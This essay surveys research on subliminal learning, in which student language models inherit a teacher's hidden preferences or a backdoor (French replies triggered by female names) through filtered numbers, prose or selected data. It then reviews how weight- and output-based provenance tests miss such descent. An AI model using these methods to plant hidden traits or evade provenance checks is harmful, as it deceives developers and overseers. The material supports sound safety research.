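Most of these students were trained with LoRA. The rank of a LoRA update BA is the number of columns in B. At rank 1, training can change each weight matrix in only one direction, whereas full fine-tuning can change it in any direction.

Nief and colleagues claim that subliminal learning exists only because of this restriction. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the effect first grew and then shrank as the rank rose. A preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. The preference for dolphins did not pass at any rank, and no preference passed under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues suggest that at some ranks the student cannot match the teacher's numbers without also changing its preferences.

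The preference also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. One student was trained with this prompt on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same prompt, 12.9% with no system prompt, and 19.9% under a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. Students trained under the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of their answers under that prompt, and in about 1% or less under Qwen's.

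Nief and colleagues tested where the preference is stored by applying the LoRA update only while the student processed the word "Qwen" in the prompt. This restored most of the effect. Applying the update everywhere except at that word removed almost all of the effect. An investigator who tests a suspected student under the wrong system prompt could therefore miss an inherited preference.

The claim about LoRA has held up less well. Nief and colleagues trained every rank with the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U with that rate, but it disappeared when they tuned the rate separately for each rank. Transfer then fell steadily as the rank rose.

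Full fine-tuning can also transfer a preference if the student has enough data. With 25,800 lists, a fully fine-tuned student named cats in only 3% of its answers. With 500,000, the preference transferred strongly under full fine-tuning and at every LoRA rank that Feng and colleagues tested. Preferences for owls and dogs each needed a million lists, after which a fully fine-tuned student named owls in 86% of its answers.

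Repeating the same lists transferred the preference less effectively than adding new ones. Students with high-rank updates still had a weaker preference after 40 passes over 10,000 lists than students had after two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small set of examples, but that with more examples, a general shift towards the teacher, including its preference, becomes the simpler way to fit the data. Developers often limit side effects of training with penalties that keep the weights close to their original values. In high-rank LoRA students, such penalties strengthened the transfer, possibly for the same reason.

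Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that produced the strongest preference, a choice a developer would have no reason to make. When they instead chose the rates at which students best predicted new lists from the teacher, the preferences for cats and dolphins still passed at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs passed only weakly at any rank. Their results show that full fine-tuning can pass on a preference, but they don't show that ordinary training usually does.

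Evidence from other set-ups also contradicts the claim that LoRA is necessary. Tang and colleagues found transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M with 10,000 lists, but only when they used plain gradient descent. With AdamW, a common method that adjusts the step size for each weight, they found no transfer at any of the eight learning rates they tried. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) biased the teacher with a steering vector instead of a prompt, and preferences then passed much more reliably, with or without LoRA. When Feng and colleagues repeated this method, fully fine-tuned students acquired the preference from 10,000 lists.

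Morgulis and Hewitt also passed on a preference for a specific phrase of several words, which earlier attempts using system prompts had failed to do. How the experimenter creates the preference therefore affects what the student can inherit.

The same experiments weaken Blank and colleagues' claim that subliminal learning needs an adaptive method such as AdamW. They argue that with plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients drown out the signal. But Tang and colleagues got plain gradient descent to work with LoRA by using a learning rate several hundred times larger. Feng and colleagues also needed more varied data. Their student acquired the preference from 100,000 different lists, but not from 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of training steps.

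### Do the two models need a common origin?

Cloud and colleagues found that preferences passed through numbers mostly between copies of the same model. Together with the theorem, this suggested that two models might need a common starting point for a preference to pass between them. To test this, Tang and colleagues needed models that differed in only one respect at a time.

Tang and colleagues used variants of Pythia-160M, but they found by comparing early checkpoints that the published records of these models were wrong. Three variants that should have had their own starting weights had been reset to those of the original Pythia-160M after one step of training. Tang and colleagues trained replacements with different starting weights. They also used OLMo models trained on different collections of text, and they paired Pythia models with larger Pythia models and with OLMo.

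Tang and colleagues tried many training settings for each pair of models. Most students of unrelated teachers acquired little or no preference. An average could have hidden a few real successes, so the team counted exceedances instead. For each pair and animal, they found the highest probability that any control student gave the animal under any setting, then counted one exceedance for every student of a biased teacher that gave it a higher probability. For example, if the highest control probability for "dog" was 1.5%, a student that gave it 1.6% would count.

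Some students would pass this threshold by luck. To find out how many, Tang and colleagues grouped the students with the same pair of models and the same training settings, usually ten students of biased teachers and one control. In each group they picked a student at random and relabelled it as the control. They then found the new thresholds, counted again, and repeated the procedure 20,000 times. Chance produced more exceedances than the third column of this table shows in only 5% of the repetitions:

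| Relationship between the two base models | Exceedances | Chance level | Median gain among exceedances (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | | |
| Same model | 5,806 of 6,000 (97%) | 258 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different text order | 5,730 of 12,120 (47%) | 383 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same text order | 957 of 6,000 (16%) | 264 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 5,010 of 26,879 (19%) | 586 | 0.8 |
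| **OLMo** | | | |
| Same model | 907 of 1,050 (86%) | 62 | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different text | 785 of 2,100 (37%) | 101 | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same text | 501 of 1,050 (48%) | 61 | 3.4 |
| Both different | 767 of 2,100 (37%) | 101 | 2.5 |
| **Different size or design** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 1,703 of 9,600 (18%) | 401 | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 774 of 5,520 (14%) | 229 | 2.5 |

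Every row is far above chance, so transfer does not require a shared start. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives a reason to expect transfer when the start is shared but does not cover other cases.

The gains are much smaller between different models, and they were typically even smaller than the last column shows, because it excludes every student that failed to beat the controls. In the Pythia row where both properties differ, it excludes 81% of the students. A gain of 0.8 points is still not negligible for these models, which gave the chosen animals probabilities of only 0.11% to 1.24% before training. A few students gained far more, up to 61 points.

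Sharing starting weights clearly strengthened transfer in Pythia but made no detectable difference in OLMo. Even repeating the same training was not equivalent to copying the finished model. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M from the same starting weights, on the same text in the same order, but on different hardware. Preferences passed between this model and the original only about as well as between models that had seen their text in different orders.

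The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after 20 passes over the numbers, and such long training damaged the students. In a related experiment of the same length, the students that acquired the preference became worse at predicting ordinary text by about 1 to 4 nats per token, so the probability they typically gave the correct next token fell to between about a third and a fiftieth of its earlier value. A developer would probably discard such a model. However, Tang and colleagues could detect transfer after much shorter training, and in OLMo-1B their training barely affected the students' general ability.

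The length of training also affects the comparison between related and unrelated models. In Pythia, transfer between copies of the same model usually peaked after three to ten passes through the data and then declined, while transfer between different models kept rising. In two of 72 comparisons, a student from a different base model ended up with a stronger preference than a student from the teacher's own base.

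Tang and colleagues trained teachers and students from 13 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and tested every combination. The strength of transfer was close to the teacher's ability to pass on a preference multiplied by the student's ability to acquire one. These abilities developed at different times, so a checkpoint could be a good teacher and a poor student. A teacher's numbers may therefore influence another model even if they have no effect on a copy of the teacher's own base.

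Larger chat models show a similar gap between related and unrelated students. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model, each with seven or eight billion weights, on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. The Qwen students named cats in 57% to 80% of their answers. The Llama students named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

### When the teacher supplies probabilities

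Differences between models matter much less in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's own text. Tang and colleagues tested 30 pairs of different models, including Pythia models of several sizes, a Pythia and an OLMo model, and two generations of Qwen models. The trait they tested was a preference for bears, and they removed from training every continuation that mentioned an animal from a long list.

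In 26 of the 30 pairs, the student's probability of naming bears rose by at least two percentage points on average. The other four pairs all combined a large teacher with Pythia-160M. In 13 pairs, the student acquired a stronger preference from a different model than from a teacher based on a copy of itself.

This is weaker evidence for a hidden signal than it may appear, because the teacher gave the word "bear" a probability at every position, even though the text did not mention bears, and the student learned to match it. Tang and colleagues tested how much this mattered by limiting training to the teacher's ten most probable tokens and excluding 43 animal names. Transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but did not vanish. Transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M almost disappeared. Most of what passed between these two different models was therefore an explicit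 preference for the word "bear".

A teacher's own answers also don't fully predict what it will pass on this way. Tang and colleagues created the preference by fine-tuning teachers on documents that describe bears as the best-loved animal. When they moved those statements from the end of each document to the beginning, the teachers were about as biased as before, but their students acquired much less of the preference.

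### Filtered prose and selected text

Prose can carry a preference in more ways than numbers can. In phantom transfer, a method Draganov and colleagues introduced in 2026, a teacher with a preference for something such as the United Kingdom answers ordinary instructions. The experimenters then remove every answer that refers to the subject, using fixed rules and a language model that looks for subtle hints. Students from other model families still acquire the preference.

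Feng and colleagues found that the filtering was incomplete. About one in 200 published answers from a teacher that preferred Catholicism contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". A different language model, given the same filtering instructions, rejected about half of the answers it checked that contained these words, but only 2% of the others. Feng and colleagues then generated new answers from the same teacher and filtered them with the stricter model. A student trained on these answers named Catholicism about half as often as before, although they ran this comparison only once. If the answers contain faint hints that any model can understand, that would explain why phantom transfer crosses model families more easily than transfer through number lists does.

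Traits other than preferences can also pass through unrelated text. Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues in which a teacher learned to count letters in strings of words. The teacher answered 93% of the questions correctly, compared with 10% for the untrained model. Students trained on its answers to 11,000 ordinary instructions became better at counting letters than control students, although they never saw a counting question. In another experiment, a teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a female name. Students learned this backdoor from the teacher's probabilities on lists of numbers, but only with LoRA. In both experiments, teacher and student were copies of the same model.

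The teacher need not write anything at all. Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that a preference can pass between model families through existing text that the teacher only helped to select. Their method, logit-linear selection, starts from a public dataset in which each question has a preferred and a rejected answer. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the teacher scores each pair with and without a system prompt that tells it to love owls:

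w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

Here π is the probability that the teacher gives an answer, p is the question, s is the system prompt, and r⁺ and r⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose the two answers have log-probabilities of −40 and −42 without the owl prompt, a difference of 2. If the prompt changes them to −39 and −43, the difference becomes 4 and w is 2. A positive score means the prompt moves the teacher towards the preferred answer.

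The experimenters keep the highest-scoring pairs and train the student to make each preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Each pair favours the owl prompt only slightly, but they all favour it. Feng and colleagues repeated the method with OLMo-2-1B-Instruct as both teacher and student. The student acquired the preference for owls with some datasets and settings.

The selection might favour answers faintly associated with owls, like the leftover hints in phantom transfer, and these associations could help the preference pass between model families. Whatever carries the preference, every word of the training text can come from people or from models with no preference for owls. But the student would behave differently without the teacher's scores, so it meets the condition for descent through data if scores count as outputs.

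## Why do comparisons of weights miss this kind of descent?

A teacher model can pass on a preference through lists of numbers, or by scoring text that other people wrote, without anyone copying its weights. Yet many methods for reconstructing a model's ancestry compare weights. Researchers developed these methods partly because public records are poor. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) reports that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a website with over a million public models, come with no information about their origins, although anyone can download their weights.

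### Building a family tree from weights

MoTHer, the method that Horwitz and colleagues developed, takes a collection of models and works out which ones developers fine-tuned from which. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a model stays close to its parent. MoTHer measures the distance between two models, u and v, layer by layer:

ℓ(u, v) = (1/L) Σ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖

L is the number of layers, and ‖uₗ − vₗ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two models' weights in layer l. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models.

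LoRA fine-tuning can be traced more exactly, because a rank-8 update changes each weight matrix by a matrix of rank at most 8. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent, one with rank 8 and one with rank 16, can differ by a matrix of rank up to 24. For LoRA models, MoTHer therefore uses the rank of the difference as the distance, taking the highest rank across layers.

The distance between two models' weights is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. To work out the order, MoTHer uses kurtosis, E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])², where w is a weight and μ is the average weight in the layer. Kurtosis is high when a few weights lie far from the rest. Horwitz and colleagues found that it rose almost steadily during broad pretraining and fell during specialised fine-tuning. In a pair of fine-tuned models, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent.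 The user has to specify which kind of training applies, because the rule reverses for pretraining.

MoTHer first clusters the models by distance, so that unrelated families form separate trees. Within each cluster, it scores every arrow from one model to another by the distance between them, plus a penalty if the arrow runs against the direction indicated by kurtosis. An algorithm then finds the minimum directed spanning tree, which is the set of arrows with the lowest total score that connects all the models to a single root, with exactly one arrow into every other model.

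Suppose three fine-tuned models have distances of 1.0 (A to B), 1.1 (B to C) and 1.5 (A to C). The kurtosis is 9 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, and the penalty is 0.3. The chain A → B → C has a total of 2.1. The reverse chain has a total of 2.7 because the penalty applies to both arrows, and the tree with B and C as children of A has a total of 2.5. MoTHer would choose the first chain because it has the lowest total.

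Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer mainly on image-recognition models. Each of their four main collections contained 105 models from five unrelated bases. MoTHer placed 100% of the arrows correctly when the models used LoRA with varying ranks, 96% when the ranks were all the same, 94% under full fine-tuning, and 83% in a mixed collection. It also recovered all but one of the links among five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. These are good results, although the researchers gave the method the number of trees to look for.

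### Where a text teacher would go in the tree

By definition, every model in a MoTHer tree except the root has exactly one parent, and all the models in a tree share the same design. Both rules exclude the relationship between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The distilled model's one parent is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model whose weights it started from. R1 has a different design, so it belongs to a different tree, and MoTHer's distance between the two models is undefined because their tables of weights have different shapes.

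Comparing weights would also fail if a teacher and student had the same architecture but started from different random weights. Their weights would be far apart, so MoTHer would put them in separate trees.

R1's own training is a harder case because the checkpoint that wrote R1's reasoning examples shared a base with R1. A correct family tree based on weights would show two branches from that base and no arrow from one to the other.

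Allowing a model to have several parents would help with merged models, which developers make by combining the weights of two or more models. In a preliminary experiment, Horwitz and colleagues could identify both parents of a merged model, but they leave a full method to future work. Searching for a second set of inherited weights would still miss a teacher that contributed only text, because the student inherits none of that teacher's weights.

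### The permutation test

MoTHer finds the most likely parent among the models it has, but it doesn't calculate how often two unrelated models would look equally alike by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that calculates this.

The test relies on a symmetry in the way language models work. Each layer of a typical model contains a component with thousands of hidden units. Each unit computes a number from the layer's input, and the layer adds up the units' contributions. In the models that Zhu and colleagues studied, the component computes

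f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where G, U and D are tables of weights, σ is a fixed function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Row 17 of G, row 17 of U and column 17 of D all belong to unit 17. Anyone can renumber the units by moving their rows and columns together, and the output stays the same because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

The test has four steps:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, comparing unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.
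2. Make many copies of the first model and shuffle the hidden units of each copy at random.
3. Measure how similar each shuffled copy is to the second model.
4. Rank the original among the copies. The p-value is the original's rank divided by the total number of versions, where rank 1 is the most similar.

If one model descends from the other through weights, the original ranks first, which gives a p-value of 0.01 with 99 shuffled copies. Fine-tuning leaves the units in place, so unit 17 of the child still resembles unit 17 of the parent, and shuffling destroys the match. If the models started from separate random weights, the numbering of the units is arbitrary, so the original order has no advantage over a shuffled one and every p-value is equally likely.

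Zhu and colleagues prove this by assuming that neither the first model's random initialization nor its training depends on how its units are numbered. Standard training methods satisfy the assumption about training, but a method that set each unit's learning rate by the unit's number would not. The proof makes no assumption about how the second model was trained.

Shuffling thousands of times takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also developed a faster version. It pairs each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other, checks whether the paired units have similar numbers, and combines the results from all the layers. The combined p-values can be extremely small.

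The researchers tested the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the Llama-7B design. The models in 69 pairs had a common origin, and the test identified all 69. One of these pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in its original training. The p-value for this pair was below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the software to represent.

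Comparing the models' next-token probabilities was a less reliable way to detect descent through weights than comparing the weights themselves. Code Llama descends from Llama 2 through weights, but two independently trained models had probabilities closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama did.

The test doesn't distinguish a parent and child from two children of the same parent. It also isn't meant to detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues treat only the starting weights as random and explicitly count two models with separate random starts as independent, even if one was trained on the other's outputs.

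### Why the test cannot detect a teacher's outputs

The test's design makes it insensitive to distillation, so that classification is not a convention that a better version of the test could drop. Zhu and colleagues' theorem does not quite prove this insensitivity, because it assumes that the second model is statistically independent of the first. A student is not independent of its teacher, since a different teacher would have produced a different student. However, their argument still works under a weaker condition.

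θ₁ denotes the teacher's weights, and f(θ₁) denotes the outputs they produce, including text, probabilities and scores. The student's weights θ₂ depend on its starting weights s, the teacher's outputs f(θ₁), and other training choices r, such as the order of the examples.

θ₂ = B(s, f(θ₁), r)

Now let πθ₁ be the teacher with its hidden units shuffled. The argument has three steps:

1. Shuffling doesn't change the outputs, so f(πθ₁) = f(θ₁). The shuffled teacher would have produced exactly the same student.
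2. The teacher's random start and its training treat all unit positions alike, so the shuffled teacher was as likely to arise as the real one.
3. The student therefore contains no information about which ordering was the real one. The real teacher is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled copies, so every p-value is equally likely.

With 99 shuffled copies, a student with its own random start would get a p-value of 0.01 only 1% of the time, as often as an unrelated model. This holds for any measure of similarity and any amount of training on the teacher's outputs, even if the student came to match the teacher perfectly.

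The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The student's starting weights must be independent of the teacher's, which excludes pairs with a common base. The teacher must satisfy the theorem's two symmetry assumptions and influence the student only through outputs that shuffling leaves unchanged. The argument does not cover forms of distillation that train the student to reproduce the teacher's hidden units one by one, because the numbering of the units then affects the student. The argument also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round each sum, so adding the same terms in another order can change an output very slightly.

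An experiment by Zhu and colleagues is consistent with this reasoning, although neither model in it taught the other. They trained two OLMo models, each with seven billion weights, on the same dataset, but started them from different random weights and showed them the examples in a different order. Training on the same text did not make the models look related: at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, the p-values from three versions of the test ranged from 0.06 to 0.93.

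### Tests that ignore the order of the units

Someone who copies a model can defeat the permutation test by shuffling the model's hidden units, which doesn't change its behaviour. Researchers have therefore built tests that don't depend on how the units are numbered. The derivation above doesn't apply to these tests, so they could in principle detect a teacher.

Each hidden unit multiplies two intermediate values, one from G and one from U. Zhu and colleagues' second test runs both models on the same text and pairs up their units by the G values, then again by the U values. The two pairings largely agree if the models are related, whatever the order of the units, but only by chance if they are unrelated. The researchers can't prove that the result is an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs.

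This test also works between models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B, and the test matched layers of the smaller model to the layers of the larger one that they probably came from. MoTHer's restriction to one design per tree is therefore a limitation of that method, not of weight comparisons in general.

Another experiment shows that training on outputs can recreate some internal structure. The researchers took Vicuna 7B, which descends from Llama 2 through weights, and replaced the hidden units of one layer with twice as many new ones with random weights. They trained the new units to reproduce the old layer's outputs on random inputs. The second test still linked the new layer to the corresponding layer of Llama 2, with a result below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for each of the 32 layers they tried.

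The new layer had inherited its structure through outputs alone, so this is a small case of descent through data. But its training provided far more information than ordinary distillation does. It was trained on the complete numerical output of a single layer, for as many inputs as the researchers wanted, while a student trained on text gets only the words produced after dozens of layers. The rest of Vicuna also kept its inherited weights. The result is a reason to try the test on real students, but it doesn't show that the test would identify their teachers.

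The same paper reports a link between GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, a smaller distilled version of it. The paper lists the pair as not independent but doesn't count distillation as dependence, which implies that DistilGPT2 also took its starting weights from GPT-2. The link therefore doesn't show that comparing weights can detect distillation alone.

### HuRef, REEF and AttnDiff

Other methods compute a fingerprint for each model, a set of measurements that should stay similar in its copies. HuRef (2024) combines tables of weights so that the results stay the same when the weights are rearranged in simple ways. Zhu and colleagues found other rearrangements that defeat it. REEF (2025) compares two models' hidden states, the internal numbers they produce while processing the same questions.

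In *ATTNDIFF*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) base their fingerprint on attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when processing the current one. They write pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". For each pair, they record how attention changes in every part of the model and reduce each change to three numbers.

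The researchers make a table for each model that shows how similar its reactions to any two of the 60 sentence pairs are. To score two models, they subtract the averages from the tables and then calculate the tables' cosine similarity, a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Every model's table is the same size, so the method can compare models with different designs.

AttnDiff can detect descent through weights even after changes that make simpler comparisons fail. It gave Llemma and Llama 2 a score of 0.99, although the cosine similarity of their weights had fallen to 0.51. It also gave 0.99 to a version of Llama 2 cut down to 1.3 billion weights, which HuRef scored at only 0.35.

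Related and unrelated models are harder to tell apart than these scores suggest. Zhang and colleagues report that unrelated models score below 0.22. But when they classified 36 related and 33 unrelated models with a threshold of 0.25, they found all the related ones with a precision of 82%, which implies that they also misclassified eight unrelated models as related. A threshold of 0.90 removed these errors but missed eight of the related models.

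REEF and AttnDiff need access to a model's internal activations, so they can't compare a student with GPT-4o or another teacher that outsiders can use only through a commercial service. They could compare a student with R1, because DeepSeek has published R1's weights.

### A student compared with its base

Zhang and colleagues report that AttnDiff is robust to distillation, and they describe the evidence as scores for "teacher–student pairs". The table below gives the models they actually compared, with three of their similarity scores:

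| Student | Compared with | Weights (cosine) | REEF | AttnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Open-R1-Distill | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9998 | 0.9926 | 0.9873 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.9867 | 0.7512 | 0.9875 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Open-R1-Distill | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9988 | 0.9779 | 0.9969 |
| A Llama 2 7B model distilled to produce watermarked text | Llama 2 7B | 0.9997 | 0.9830 | 0.9998 |

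The second column lists the students' base models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B learned from text produced during R1's development, but the table compares it with Qwen2.5-14B, which supplied its starting weights. The names of the first and third students suggest that they also learned from R1's text, but none of the comparisons includes R1. The weights in all four rows are almost identical, and descent through weights would produce a high score whoever the teacher was.

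The scores do support the narrower claim that fine-tuning on a teacher's text doesn't hide where a student's weights came from. That is useful to a company whose model someone has copied. But Zhang and colleagues also list distillation into a different design as a way to disguise a stolen model. The table doesn't test this, because each student has the same design as its base.

The aims of fingerprinting a model and tracing its text teacher partly conflict. A fingerprint is meant to stay the same however much further training a copied model receives, so it will also tend to be unaffected by what a student learned from a teacher's text. REEF's lower score for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B counts as a weakness for a fingerprint, but it shows that the student's hidden states had moved away from those of its base. They may have moved towards R1's, or just changed because of long training on mathematics.

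A more informative experiment would score R1 against the student, the student's base, and a control student trained on another model's solutions to the same problems. If the score with the student were clearly the highest, R1's text would probably have left an internal trace in the student.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to such a comparison with FuseLLM-7B, which combines Llama 2 7B with OpenLLaMA 7B and MPT-7B through their probability distributions. Its weights are almost identical to Llama 2's (cosine similarity 0.9997), so OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B served as teachers and contributed no weights. FuseLLM scores 0.80 with OpenLLaMA and 0.79 with MPT-7B on AttnDiff. If these scores are right, a teacher's probabilities can leave a strong internal trace.

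However, the score for MPT-7B conflicts with other scores in the paper. CKA is a cosine, so each score corresponds to an angle. FuseLLM's score with Llama 2 is 0.996, an angle of about 5 degrees, and Llama 2's score with MPT-7B is 0.219, about 77 degrees. FuseLLM must be at least 72 degrees from MPT-7B, so the score between them can't exceed about 0.30. The three scores could all be correct only if they came from different sets of sentences or different settings, and the paper doesn't mention such a difference. The FuseLLM result is therefore weak evidence until someone repeats it.

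### When teacher and student share a base

Comparing weights might still reveal that a student was trained on a teacher's text if both models started from the same known base. An investigator can subtract the base's weights from each model's weights and compare the changes. The theorem on shared starting weights gives a reason to expect these changes to align.

When two models share a base, ordinary tests of common origin can't show whether one was trained on the other's outputs, because they detect the shared base. Any two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 get a tiny p-value in the permutation test, even if neither learned from the other. The investigator has to look for more similarity than the common base explains.

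Write δ_T for the teacher's change from the base, δ_S for the student's and c for the cosine similarity between them. The distance between the two models is then given by

‖δ_T − δ_S‖² = ‖δ_T‖² + ‖δ_S‖² − 2c‖δ_T‖‖δ_S‖

Suppose both changes have length 10. If they are unrelated, c is about 0 and the models are 14.1 apart. If c is 0.2, the distance falls to 12.6. If c is above 0.5, the models are closer to each other than to their base, and MoTHer could draw an arrow between teacher and student. The influence would be real, but the arrow would wrongly show it as descent through weights.

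An experiment by Horwitz and colleagues gives some idea of how the weights of models with a common base compare when no teacher is involved. They fine-tuned three copies of an image model on the same data, changing only the random seed. Even so, each copy's weights were closer to the base's than to those of the other copies. If the three changes from the base were about the same length, the cosine similarity between any two of them was below 0.5. The researchers did not test a teacher and its student.

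Zhu, Zhang and their colleagues didn't measure this alignment either. Blank and colleagues compared shifts in activations, but their teacher got its preference from a system prompt, so there was no δ_T to compare.

A convincing measurement would need a control student trained from the same base on the same prompts, but with a different teacher. Only alignment beyond the control's would be evidence of the teacher's influence. Even then, the theorem describes small steps under particular conditions, while real training takes many steps, often with adaptive methods such as AdamW. Further training after distillation could also hide the alignment.

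R1's development would be a natural test case for the method if the weights of the checkpoint that wrote its reasoning examples were available. The method would not work for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose base shares no known weights with R1's.

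## Do family trees built from model outputs show it?

The permutation test on weights cannot detect a teacher that supplied only text. A family tree built from models' answers might do better, since a student picks up some of its teacher's way of answering. It could also include commercial models whose weights are not public.

### Prompts as genes

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method from population genetics. Geneticists compare two populations by choosing some genes and measuring how common each variant, or allele, is in each population. In PhyloLM, each language model is a population, each prompt is a gene, and each possible continuation is an allele.

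The prompts are the first 20 to 100 characters of passages from collections of mathematical text and computer code. Yax and colleagues used 128 prompts and sampled 32 continuations of each from every model. Because models divide text into tokens differently, they compared the first four characters of each continuation instead of the first token. The similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √[Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²]

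where P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's answers to prompt g that begin with a, and each sum covers all prompts and continuations. S is 1 if the two models have the same shares throughout and 0 if they never give the same continuation. Here is an invented example with two prompts:

| Prompt | Continuation | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The weather today is" | "sunny" | 0.8 | 0.6 |
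| "The weather today is" | "cold" | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "The surgeon asked for a" | "scalpel" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "The surgeon asked for a" | "nurse" | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the two shares in each row and adding the results gives 0.48 + 0.08 + 0.50 + 0 = 1.06. The squared shares add up to 1.68 for the first model and 1.02 for the second, so the similarity is S = 1.06/√(1.68 × 1.02), or about 0.81. PhyloLM then converts this to a distance with D = −log S, which is about 0.21 here.

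The distances between all pairs of models form a matrix, and an algorithm called neighbour joining turns the matrix into a tree. At each step it joins the two models, i and j, with the lowest value of

Q(i, j) = (n − 2) d(i, j) − R(i) − R(j)

where n is the number of models, d(i, j) is the distance between the two, and R(i) is the sum of model i's distances to all the others. The algorithm replaces the pair with a new node, which stands for a presumed ancestor, and repeats the process.

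Subtracting the sums corrects for models that have changed more than their relatives. Suppose A and B come from one parent and C and D from another, but B and D were fine-tuned much more heavily. The distances are 0.5 for A–B and C–D, 0.3 for A–C, 0.6 for A–D and B–C, and 0.9 for B–D. A is closest to C, but the algorithm joins A to its true sibling, B, because Q is lower for A and B (−2.4) than for A and C (−2.2).

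### The test on the Mistral family

Yax and colleagues checked PhyloLM on nine models whose developers had disclosed their origins. Mistral 7B is the ancestor of the other eight. Three of its descendants, Zephyr 7B Beta, OpenChat 3.5 and OpenHermes 2.5, are the parents of the remaining five. The researchers gave PhyloLM only the five youngest models. With the mathematical prompts, it recovered the correct tree. With the code prompts, it recovered the same branches but put the root in the wrong place. Neighbour joining doesn't determine a root, so the researchers left their larger trees unrooted.

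This result is encouraging, but the test was small, because five models can form only 15 unrooted trees in which every fork has three branches. All the true links in the test were also links through weights.

The test left out the four ancestors because neighbour joining places every species it receives at the tip of a branch. This usually causes no problem in biology, where the common ancestors of living species are usually extinct. But Mistral 7B is still available, and a tree that includes it shows it as a leaf beside its own descendants instead of at the fork where they separate. Yax and colleagues therefore advise readers to interpret only the relative distances and positions of the models in such trees.

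PhyloLM's larger trees cover 111 open and 45 closed models, and most families form recognisable clusters. The collection includes Llama 7B, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and Alpaca 7B, which Stanford researchers made by fine-tuning Llama 7B on text from text-davinci-003. Yax and colleagues list Llama 7B as Alpaca's parent and report that the Llama models form clear clusters apart from other families. A reader of the tree would therefore see no link between Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003. The teacher may still have influenced Alpaca's answers. A simple check would be to test whether Alpaca is closer to text-davinci-003 than Llama 7B is.

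### Why two models may answer alike

Models can give similar answers because they share weights or because they were trained on another model's outputs. For example, Llama and Gemma became hard to tell apart after training on the same ChatGPT dialogues.

Shared training data can have a similar effect. In PhyloLM's tree, OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models are close together although different organisations trained them. Yax and colleagues attribute this to similar web text. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same next word. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium agreed on 64% of prompts, and two Pythia models trained on versions of the same text agreed on 62%. The average across the pretrained models was 33%.

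Similar later training can also place models close together in the tree. Two versions of OpenChat form their own group within the Llama 13B family, which Yax and colleagues attribute to similar fine-tuning data. Similar ability may also place models close together. The researchers used PhyloLM's similarities to predict benchmark scores for families they had left out when fitting the predictor, and the predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true scores.

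Related models can also look far apart. With code prompts, Falcon 7B was closer to the larger Falcon 40B than to Falcon 7B Instruct, its own fine-tuned version. How a researcher accesses a model also affects the result, because chat services add hidden text to each prompt. Mistral 7B accessed through a chat service did not appear close to the same model run directly.

Claude 3 resembled Google's Gemini and PaLM models on code prompts. Yax and colleagues suggest that the developers may have used similar training data or text generated by another model. The distances between the models fit both explanations equally well, so the two are hard to separate for closed models.

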